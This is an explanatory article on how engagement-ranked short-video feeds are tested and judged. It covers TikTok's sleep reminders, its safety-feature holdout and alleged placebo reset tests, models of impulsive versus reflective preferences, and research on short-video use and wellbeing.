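Leakage can also make the worse system win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks whatever has done best so far, with algorithms that sometimes try alternatives. On its own, the greedy algorithm can keep picking an inferior option indefinitely. In a shared test, it looks better because it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without running any itself. If a company then gave it to everyone, it would have no experiments left to learn from. Li and colleagues proved that the true loss grows in proportion to the length of the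 test, while the misleading advantage grows only logarithmically. They suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If the average result for all users gets worse, the test probably chose the wrong algorithm.

*Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), recommends that platforms run holdout experiments continuously, exempting some users from design changes for 12 months or more. It also recommends that platforms publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. A year would have been long enough to find out when the effect on late-night viewing ended. A holdout would not solve the problem of shared data, since everyone else's reactions can still shape the holdout group's feed.

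### A better match, or a worse night?

The researchers interpret their result partly as a sign that the feed matched videos to viewers better, because people watched a larger share of what it offered. They suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed, but acknowledge that this use conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder.

In the researchers' model, a person's true preference is the mix of videos that makes her watch most, so a "better match" between the feed and her preference always means more viewing. The model doesn't allow for someone who watches more than she wants to. If the woman on the train stays up until 3 a.m. and regrets it, she counts as better matched than if she had put the phone down at 1.30. The experiment measured neither satisfaction nor sleep, and the researchers leave open whether users were better or worse off. Late-night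 use is also only a rough proxy for lost sleep, since some users may work night shifts, and its effect on health is a separate question.

The reminder was itself a video in a feed that learns from engagement. To get noticed, it needed a celebrity people wanted to watch, and the more they watched, the stronger the signal to show them similar videos. The platform could have excluded reactions to the reminder from its training data. If the researchers are right, that should have removed much of the lasting effect, though perhaps not the extra viewing on the first night. A plain notice outside the feed would give the recommender less engagement data, but people may find it easier to ignore.

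The same clips may have helped people who had not used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group, but the difference was only marginally significant and could easily be chance. If the effect was real, the reminder slightly reduced late-night use among people who rarely stayed up, while increasing it among those who already did.

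## TikTok's experiments on its own safeguards

A comparison group allowed the Chinese platform's researchers to tell that the sleep reminders had raised viewing. TikTok has also used comparison groups when introducing safeguards, partly to check whether a safer app would lose viewers. Reporters obtained some of the internal documents describing these tests, and American states quote others in lawsuits against the company. Much of what the public has seen therefore comes from people making a case against TikTok.

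### Fifteen million people on the old algorithm

A viewer who lingers on sad videos may end up in a rabbit hole, a long run of similar recommendations that TikTok calls a filter bubble. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes an employee who followed several accounts about pain and sadness and fell into a "negative" filter bubble within 20 minutes.

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to break up such runs, explaining publicly that some content "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters" (quoted in Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*). It did not disclose that about 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, would go without the change. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in August 2026, using a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc,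 2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky".

These 15 million people were a holdout group, left without the change so that TikTok could measure its effect. Comparing use before and after would not work well, because school holidays, news and other new features also affect how much people watch. If the company picks the holdout at random, both groups live through the same events and differ, on average, only in the algorithm:

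effect of the safeguard = average for users who have it − average for users who don't

TikTok ran what it called a "backtest", in which 90% of users got the new feature and 10% did not. Companies often try a new feature on a few users first. The Pixel Envy blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls TikTok's split odd and takes it as a sign that the company already thought the change promising.

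The document explains the number of people affected as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users, as quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). A larger holdout leaves more people unprotected but lets TikTok detect smaller effects.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that 60% of 150 million users open the app on a given day, and that one troubling theme dominates the feeds of 1% of users without the safeguard and 0.5% of those with it. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups, in percentage points.

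| People without the safeguard | Margin for daily use | Margin for troubling feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | ±0.03 | ±0.005 |
| 1.5 million | ±0.08 | ±0.02 |
| 150,000 | ±0.25 | ±0.05 |
| 15,000 | ±0.78 | ±0.16 |

A holdout of 15,000 would easily be large enough to show that the safeguard had halved the share of troubling feeds, a difference of 0.5 points. But it would be too small to detect a fall in daily use from 60% to 59.5%, a loss of 750,000 daily users. Detecting a change of 0.05 points in one day would take a group of several million. TikTok may have had other reasons for such a large holdout, such as getting separate results for rare themes or for teenagers, but 15 million is far more than it should need to test the safeguard's main purpose.

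### One teenager's feed

On 25 January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned the account of a 16-year-old from New York to the holdout. He died by suicide within a month. TikTok reviewed his account in 2023, after Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety.

The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos the user had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% broke the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, according to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. The reviewers wrote that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

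The holdout is most relevant to the 73%, since the safeguard dealt with videos that are individually acceptable. TikTok's rules already prohibited the other 10% for everyone, so those videos also suggest that moderation failed.

Senator Marsha Blackburn told Bloomberg that he had been a happy boy with no mental health issues before his feed filled with such videos. Android Authority made a stronger claim in its headline, *TikTok knowingly lied about how its algorithm led to a suicide* (2026). The review can't establish that claim. Someone already in distress may watch more sad videos and so receive more of them, which may deepen the distress. A record of the videos alone can't separate these effects.

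TikTok also chose this feed for review because the boy it belonged to had died. Nobody can tell how unusual his feed was, or how much the safeguard would have changed it, without the same count for other teenagers in the holdout and for similar teenagers who had the safeguard. According to Pixel Envy, users with the newer algorithm probably still saw depressive videos. Comparing the two groups could show how often the safeguard prevented such feeds, but not what would have happened to this boy.

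The document is much better evidence about TikTok's decision. The company had built a protection against repetitive, distressing videos and switched it on for most people, but left this account without it while the feed filled with such videos.

TikTok replied that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that its teams proactively remove content that breaks its rules. It didn't address the holdout or the 73% of videos that broke no rule. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company later confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the app less safe for them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok made those users' experience "less safe by design".

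The two sides may be using different baselines. If the safeguard worked, people in the holdout were less safe than the other 90%. The defence that they were no less safe than before holds only if they had never had the safeguard. Stanciuc describes them as people TikTok kept on the old version, whereas Carville writes that the company "switched off" the safeguard.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok on 19 August 2026. In their letter, published by Blackburn's office (2026), they accept that "testing for effectiveness is common practice" but object that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and had included minors in the test. Their 13 questions cover the number of minors in each group, any risk assessment done before the test, every metric used, and whether similar tests continue. They also ask how far the safeguard reduced exposure to harmful repetition. They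 set a deadline of 1 September. A day after it passed, News 12 reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers (*Sen. Blumenthal demands answers from TikTok over allegations it disabled safeguards*, 2026).

### The alleged placebo reset

New York's amended complaint, which a judge unsealed in October 2026, describes tests on people who, unlike those in the holdout, were trying to use a safeguard. The tool, "Algo Refresh", resets recommendations that have become unwanted or harmful. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports allegations that thousands of these users, including teenagers and children, got a version that did nothing but believed that they had reset their feeds. New York alleges that TikTok ran these "ghost" or placebo tests repeatedly in 2023, and compared how long the two groups stayed on the app and how much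 advertising revenue they brought in.

The complaint quotes an internal chat in which a product manager for digital wellbeing objected to the plan. The manager wrote that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". If the quotation is accurate, at least one employee had warned colleagues that users might find the test misleading. New York alleges that the tests then went ahead and describes who was in them and what TikTok measured, but no court has ruled on these allegations. TikTok has broadly denied the state's claims. Its public statement says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features, but does not mention placebos.

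James's original suit accused TikTok of misleading the public about how well Refresh worked (City & State, 2024). She now also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users that Refresh would reset them.

Randomly giving a dummy reset to some of the people who press the button makes it possible to measure what the real reset does. Comparing people who reset their feeds with other users would reveal little, because those who reset are probably less happy with their feeds. The placebo also separates the effect of new recommendations from the effect of believing that the feed has changed. Mozilla used a placebo button in its YouTube study for similar reasons, but its participants had volunteered for research.

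TikTok could have run a more honest test. It could have told everyone that a reset takes up to a week and randomly varied the delay, although people who knew they were waiting might have behaved differently. Or it could have offered the button to only a random half of its users, so that nobody pressed one that did nothing, and compared everyone in the two halves, whether or not they had pressed it.

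The second design needs many more people, because most of those who get the button won't use it. If a share p of them press it, the effect on the group's average is only p times the effect on those who press, so the number of people needed grows by a factor of about 1/p². If a placebo test needs 4,000 people in each group and 2% of users would press the button, the second design needs about 4,000 ÷ 0.02², or 10 million, in each group. TikTok had enough American users for this, but it would have had to withhold the button from 10 million people for a while to avoid deceiving 4,000.

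### A time limit that saved 90 seconds

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for minors, who could easily bypass or disable it. Kentucky's lawsuit of October 2024 describes how the company had tested the limit. The state had redacted the internal material, but Kentucky Public Radio was able to read it by copying and pasting the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, so what the public knows of this material comes largely from what reporters had already seen.

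In the test, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The average was still 47 minutes above the limit. Some teenagers may have cut back much more than the average. The result would have been the same if one in ten had cut 15 minutes a day and the rest had ignored the prompts.

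Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the tool by three measures, the first of which was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that none of them was a reduction in screen time. The state also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have been about 11 minutes a day and would still have left their average use more than half an hour above the limit. According to the state, an executive approved the tool on the condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's "core metrics".

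The executive's condition and a project manager's message make an innocent explanation for the 10% threshold less likely, although the threshold alone could be innocent because many companies would review any feature with such a large effect. The project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", according to Allyn and colleagues. Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. TikTok responded that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and pointed out that it had introduced the limits voluntarily. Outsiders can't check the context without the full documents, but TikTok's reply, as reported, did not dispute the 1.5-minute figure.

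The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that TikTok knew its protective tools were ineffective, either because hardly anyone used them, because they did not work as advertised, or because they did not meaningfully reduce time spent or other harms. These failures need different remedies, and TikTok could learn which problem it had only by testing. For example, it could make a good tool more prominent in the app if nobody was finding it, but would need to redesign a tool that people saw and ignored.

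### Should companies test safeguards on users?

The sleep reminders that backfired are a good reason to run such tests. TikTok's safeguard could have failed, for instance by replacing sad videos with equally upsetting ones that its software didn't recognise. Giving it to everyone at once would have protected more people if it worked, but would have made a failure harder to detect. Experts at the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommend continuous holdouts, in which some users don't receive changes, lasting a year or more.

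Medical researchers, who face a similar problem, can justify withholding a new drug from some patients while there is real doubt about whether it works, and they stop a trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. In 2021 TikTok had good reason to think that filter bubbles were a danger, but probably much less evidence that its remedy would work. That uncertainty is a fair defence, in principle, of withholding the remedy from some users, but it doesn't settle how many users to choose, which ones, or how long the test should last.

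Patients in a trial also normally agree to take part. TikTok's users knew at most that the company was testing ways to break up clusters of similar videos. Android Authority reports that when members of Congress asked in writing whether algorithm tests had ever harmed users, TikTok replied that its guidelines applied to all content and did not mention the experiment. Asking everyone for consent would have made the test less representative, because people who agree to go without a safeguard may differ from those who refuse. But Mozilla recruited more than 22,000 volunteers for its study of YouTube, more than the smallest holdout in the table, and a company could also recruit adult volunteers. Consent matters even more for the reset, because those users had already told TikTok what they wanted.

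Children can't consent in the way adults can. Massachusetts says TikTok had about 18.9 million American users under 18 in 2022, so a random 10% of users would have included almost 1.9 million of them. Excluding minors from the experiment would have protected them if the safeguard worked, but TikTok would not have learned whether it worked for the young people it most needed to protect. It would have been better to give every minor either a weaker or a stronger version of the safeguard. TikTok could then have learned which version worked better without leaving any child on the old algorithm.

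The length of the test is harder to judge. TikTok should have been able to tell within days or weeks whether feeds had become less repetitive, and after that it had little reason to leave anyone without the safeguard. Effects on mood, sleep or user retention could take months to appear. A year-long test is therefore easier to defend if the company is measuring people's health than if it is measuring retention.

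A company has reason to measure how a safeguard affects use, partly because a safeguard that drives people to an app with weaker safeguards may not protect them. The danger is that the effect on use decides the outcome, as it did when Facebook settled for a weaker demotion of objectionable posts. Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have considered withdrawing its safeguard if daily use had fallen. TikTok could have ruled that out by deciding before the test how large a reduction in troubling feeds would be enough to keep the safeguard, whatever happened to daily use.

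## Do people value what keeps them watching?

The study of sleep reminders treated a person's true preference as the mix of videos that makes her watch most. Economists call this a revealed preference because it is inferred from what she does. A stated preference is what she says she wants. If the two always agreed, a company that maximised watch time would also give people what they want.

### The case for trusting what people watch

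The defence of engagement ranking has four steps:

1. Viewers choose freely. Nobody has to finish a video, and leaving it takes one swipe.
2. People choose the option that is worth most to them.
3. So the longer someone watches a video, the more it is worth to her.
4. A company knows less than a viewer does about what is good for her. If it overrides her choices for her own benefit, it is being paternalistic.

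Much of the argument for treating watch time as a sign of what people value is reasonable. An engineer who finds wrestling clips stupid should not take them away from someone who loves them. Viewers also have to give up time to watch a video, whereas they can give any survey answer they like without giving anything up.

Viewers of a short-video feed have limited choice. They never see the hundreds of clips the system rejected. They can keep watching, swipe to an unknown clip or close the app, so 30 seconds of watching shows only that the clip seemed better than the other two options.

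*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) points out that the second step assumes both that each person has a single measure of benefit and that they always pick the option that scores highest on it. People sometimes stay up scrolling when they want to sleep, which is a reason to doubt at least one of these assumptions.

Ranking by engagement can also change what creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which creators can either improve their videos or add tricks that hold attention. If all users are alike and would get some benefit even from a video made without effort, engagement ranking leads creators to add tricks until users gain nothing from watching. Random recommendations would then serve users better. With two kinds of users, either method can be better for them.

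### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. They argue that a platform can make the host's mistake even if its only aim is to please its users.

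In their model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, she goes on to the next one automatically. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive self lets go. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is what a video is worth to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is what she would get from doing something else instead.
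- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The averages for a visit are then:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants. The second covers the videos she watches after she has had enough, when she gains nothing and loses W on each one. In the table, W is 1 and v is 2.

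| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.9 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both keep her for 20 videos on average. A visit to one is worth 20 to her and a visit to the other is worth nothing, but a company that looked only at average visit length would rate the feeds equally.

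If the company raised p to 0.92, the net value would be negative and the reflective self would stop opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. In the model, this is why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. Real users would reach that point at different levels, so they would probably leave gradually, and the company could mistake their departures for ordinary turnover.

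Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose more moreish videos are also somewhat better, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. At p = 0.5, she watches 11 videos and the visit is worth 11, which is more than it would be with no moreishness. The company would still go too far if it maximised engagement, because engagement peaks at a p of about 0.93, where she watches about 24 videos and gains nothing.

Engagement can also mislead when viewers aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a viewer wants to learn how to do a repair, and she values the time each video takes at 1. An explanation spread over 20 videos worth 1.4 each gives her a net value of 8, compared with 10 if it takes 10 videos worth 2 each. She watches twice as many videos in the first case because it takes longer to find out what she came for.

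### When engagement is still a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising value, provided that no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. The user's loss is at most:

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here α is the highest moreishness in the feed, v₀ is a typical video's value, β is how far other videos can differ from it, and T is the length of a visit to the best possible feed. If every video is worth exactly 2 and p never exceeds 0.1, the loss is at most 0.22, which is trivial for a visit worth 10. If p can reach 0.9, the limit is 18, which is more than the visit is worth, so the guarantee is useless. A feed that mixes recipes, quarrels and car crashes probably fails both conditions.

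The company can't observe p directly, but it can ask people about their visits. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the content is valuable but also very moreish. The company could also ask how many videos people had wanted to watch. In the table's second row, people would say they had wanted to watch 10 videos and the logs would show 14, which implies a p of 0.8.

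The model also supports putting breaks in the feed. An ideal break would have no moreishness and no value, and would leave people's interest in the videos unchanged. Putting one in every tenth place in the very moreish feed cuts average moreishness from 0.9 to 0.81, which shortens the visit from 19 items to about 15 and raises its net value from 1 to 4.6. The celebrity sleep reminders fell well short of this ideal because they were attractive videos themselves.

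All of this is theory, with no data from a real feed. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

### What she would be doing instead

The value of a video also depends on what it replaces. Anwar and colleagues build this into a model in which every option has two properties: enrichment, which is what the person really gets out of it, and temptation, which is its pull in the moment. People pick the option with the highest choice score:

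choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

In their simulations, λ is typically about 0.25, so temptation counts for three times as much as enrichment. Here is an invented example with that value:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary clip | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooking clip | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Family quarrel | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gambling app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
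| Sleep | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If a viewer's alternative to the feed is a gambling app, recommending the documentary, the most enriching video, gives her nothing, because she skips it and gambles. The quarrel and the cooking clip would both keep her watching, but the quarrel would give her a value of 1 and the cooking clip 5. If her alternative is sleep, the documentary becomes the best choice, because it is dull enough to send her to bed. A feed that ranks by engagement shows the quarrel in both cases.

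Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to always recommend the video with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for what the person will do if she refuses it. Adding a tempting video to the list can make her worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what is best for them.

Their simulations of 1,000 users also offer some support for ranking by engagement. When the alternatives outside the app were more tempting and less enriching than its videos, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by people's ratings, because it kept users away from something worse. The proposed strategy did best throughout, but nobody has tried it on a live platform, and even the test based on real film ratings used simulated clicks. To use the strategy, a company would also have to find out what its users would otherwise be doing, perhaps with short surveys.

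The model only partly suits a short-video feed. Anwar and colleagues say it fits YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where people consume an item almost as soon as they see it. A short-video feed starts each clip before the viewer has chosen anything, but she still decides whether to watch the next one or stop.

### What students would pay to leave together

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so anyone who keeps coming back must be getting something out of it. That would make retention a better guide to value than watch time. But someone can have good reasons to open an app she wishes did not exist, if everyone she knows uses it.

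Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this idea on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), and gave an account of the work for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it only to those whose answers implied that they would accept it.

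The students then put a price on two other situations. In one, the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to deactivate. In the other, all the participants, including the student answering, would deactivate together.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| Leaving when others may leave too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
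| Everyone leaves, users' answers | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, non-users included | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The first row shows the usual measure of a product's worth, and both apps look valuable by it. About 90% of users wanted money to leave while others stayed, but the average user would have paid to have everyone leave.

The two results are consistent if being the only person off the app is unpleasant. The average TikTok user values being on the app with everyone else $55 more than being off it alone, but values having everyone off it $24 more than having everyone on it. Being off TikTok alone is therefore $79 worse for her than being off it with everyone else. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Among users who wished the platform did not exist but still used it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The lower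 figure for TikTok makes sense because people mostly watch strangers there.

Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. On the money-backed measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off with everyone off the platform, but many would not. The participants were all students, for whom missing out may matter more than it does for older people. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time off social media together.

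The experiment measured the monetary value students placed on the apps' existence, not on how the apps rank videos. A student could want TikTok not to exist and still prefer its current ranking to any other while it exists. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that feeds and notifications may promote whatever people most fear missing, but they did not test this. They did show that even a deliberate, well-informed decision to use an app is weak evidence that its users are glad it exists.

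### Twitter's ranking against people's answers

A test of ranking has to compare different selections of posts for the same person. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like each one.

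Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. But when users rated how much they wanted to see tweets, those chosen by engagement scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to about 45 times in 100.

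The engagement ranking also showed angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). People reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading its tweets, but also happier, so it seems to have selected tweets that provoke strong feelings in general.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets using that person's answers about what they wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But most of the change came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, which made the feed more one-sided. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The re-ranking may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include, because it had only about 20 tweets to choose from and half of them had been selected for engagement.

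These results concern mainly text posts on a network built around following people, and comparable studies of short video are hard to find. One obstacle is the lack of a natural baseline. On Twitter, the researchers could compare the ranked feed with the latest posts from accounts people followed, but a short-video feed draws mostly on accounts its viewers don't follow.

The closest evidence comes from companies. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of views, because its engineers found that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine how satisfied people are. In Meta's tests on Reels, interest ratings and engagement both rose, but both of the rankings being compared relied on predicted engagement. Outside auditors could add randomly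 chosen low-ranked videos to people's feeds and ask about those as well as the high-ranked ones.

### Are deeper videos better ones?

Some researchers judge the videos instead of asking the viewers. In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score about 150,000 short videos from 0 to 6, based on their captions, category labels and transcripts. A video that mainly provokes a feeling or a laugh gets 0, one that demonstrates a procedure gets 3, and one that builds a general principle gets 6. The model gave exactly the same score as human raters 78% of the time.

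The team then trained 13 recommenders on a week of real viewing data and scored each one's top 20 recommendations for depth, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the full dataset, a random selection scored 6.59 and the recommenders scored between 6.70 and 7.59, so all of them recommended slightly deeper videos than chance would. On a smaller version of the dataset, where a random selection scored 6.90, eight recommenders scored higher, one the same and four lower. These results don't support the team's conclusion that recommenders consistently favour shallow videos.

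The recommendations were shallow because nearly all the videos were shallow. A score of 6.59 corresponds to an average level of about 0.4 out of 6. The score is low partly because videos without a usable transcript count as 0. A cook who silently shows how to fold dumplings may be teaching a procedure, but the score could miss it.

The recommenders that best predicted viewing did not choose shallower videos either. Across the 13, the correlation between predictive success and depth was −0.16 in the full dataset and +0.36 in the smaller one, and with so few recommenders, either could be due to chance. "Engagement" here means the share of the videos people went on to watch that appeared in a recommender's top 20. That share was below 3% for all 13 in the full dataset. The study did not measure how long people would watch a feed built by any of these recommenders.

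Deng and colleagues also did not ask viewers whether they wanted depth. Comedy, dance and music are among the categories most common at the bottom of the scale, while finance, law and history are among those near the top. Someone who wants to laugh after a long shift has good reason to prefer a clip that scores 0. Deng and colleagues usefully describe what the videos contain, but a company that ranked by depth would be open to the charge of paternalism, because it would be applying a standard its viewers had never accepted.

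### People's answers are biased too

What people say they want to watch is also an imperfect guide to what a feed should show them. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors joined Netflix's postal service, ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD, and returned it unwatched four months later. Self-image may be part of the reason, since ordering a classic can make people feel like someone who watches classics. But the author did finally watch it, on a 15-hour flight, so the wish was probably sincere and most evenings were just the wrong time for it. A feed that took such requests literally would show people many admirable videos that they would skip.

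Hindsight is also biased. At 7 a.m., the woman on the train is short of sleep and no longer has the enjoyment she was getting from the feed at 1.30 a.m. Her morning judgement seems wiser, but it may undervalue the fun as much as her night-time judgement undervalues the sleep. The two-selves model assumes from the start that the reflective self is right, and people who generally plan too much and enjoy too little might object.

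Ratings can also reflect temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume only that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate a video than when they choose one, reasoning that rating involves more thought. That is plausible for a film review, but less so for a survey that someone taps through in a second to get to the next clip. The people who answer such surveys are also a self-selected group, as *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes.

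Real money should make people answer more carefully, and it can change their answers a good deal. In the student experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having TikTok on campus when money was at stake, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when no money was involved. If people claimed to dislike TikTok only to look good, the question without money should have produced the higher figure. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since one question covered four weeks on one campus and the other covered the whole world, but the gap still shows that one question isn't enough to establish what someone wants.

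Anwar and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender has to serve one of the two selves, and that serving the reflective one imposes nothing on people beyond their own wishes. They propose letting users choose at the outset between an engagement feed and an enrichment feed, and predict that users would always choose enrichment, because the self that plans ahead would be making the choice.

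The prediction is too confident, because it comes from the model rather than from observing people's choices. The proposal answers the objection well, because the viewer sets the standard and the company only applies it. Engagement ranking also fails that test, because viewers have no part in setting its weights.

The choice would also have to withstand later impulses. Someone who picks the enrichment feed on a Sunday afternoon can switch back at 1.30 a.m. on Tuesday. The app could make each change take effect a day later, so that she could still choose either feed but couldn't switch on impulse.

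## Does short-video use lower wellbeing?

People who watch a lot of short videos report somewhat worse mental health than people who watch few. The videos may not be the cause, because people who already feel low may watch more. If the videos do cause harm, it could come from the time they take up, whatever the app shows, or from a feed that ranks videos by predicted engagement.

Surveys can show whether heavy users have lower wellbeing. To learn whether use is the cause, researchers have to ask randomly chosen people to stop or cut down. To learn whether the feed's ranking is the cause, they have to change the feed and let people watch as much as they like. There are hundreds of surveys on social media and about 40 randomised trials of using less of it, but only a handful of trials that change a short-video feed.

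### How much worse heavy users feel

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a review led by Lan Nguyen of Griffith University, combined 71 studies of short-form video, covering 98,299 participants. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Here, 0 means no linear link with video use, and a negative figure means that heavier users tend to do worse. The correlation was −0.34 for cognition and −0.21 for mental health. The strongest links were with inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41), and attention (−0.38) within cognition, and with stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33) within mental health.

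A correlation of −0.21 means that differences in use are associated with about 4% of the variation in people's mental health. If use and mental health both followed a bell curve and we picked two people at random, the heavier user would have worse mental health about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link. The heavier user would have worse attention about 62 times in 100.

But "use" in the review covers several things. Brown (2025) breaks them down in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, a sceptical article in the magazine Reason. The table's third column is calculated from the second.

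| How studies measured use | Correlation with mental health | Times in 100 that the higher scorer fares worse | Correlation with cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction scales | −0.32 | 60 | −0.37 |
| Emotional attachment to the app | −0.14 | 54 | −0.55 |
| Time spent | −0.10 (not significant) | 53 | −0.20 |
| Frequency | −0.05 (not significant) | 52 | – |

The addiction scales measure habitual, uncontrollable use. People with poor self-control tend to score high on these scales and badly on tests of inhibitory control, so part of the correlation between the two comes from measuring the same trait twice. Time spent is the measure closest to what a feed maximises, and its link with mental health is weak. The findings on cognition, which caused most of the alarm, come from only 14 studies, all in China.

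Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, found a similar split between problematic and routine use in 48 studies with 85,733 participants. Problematic use was associated with lower subjective wellbeing (−0.26). Routine use had no significant link with stress or negative mood, and routine users were, if anything, slightly less anxious (−0.16). The anxiety figure needs checking because it falls outside the confidence interval given in the paper's abstract (−0.26 to −0.25).

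Brown argues that if the videos themselves caused the harm, people who watched longer should be clearly worse off. This is a reasonable test, but most studies ask people to estimate their own viewing, and poor estimates tend to weaken a correlation. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.4 with what people's phones record, a true correlation of −0.25 between viewing and mental health would show up as −0.10. The errors could also exaggerate the correlation, if people who feel bad about their viewing overestimate it. The weak result for time spent is therefore less reassuring than Brown suggests.

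### Which came first?

The woman on the train may sleep badly because she scrolls until 1.30 a.m., or she may scroll that late because she can't sleep. A survey taken at one moment would find the same correlation either way, and also if something else, such as losing a job, gave her both more free time and more worries. Dolan (2025) explains in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* that most of the studies in Nguyen's review were of this kind, and that few allowed for people's other social media use. Dolan also describes a brain-scan study that found more grey matter in parts of the brain in students with high short-video addiction scores, but this difference could have come before the habit.

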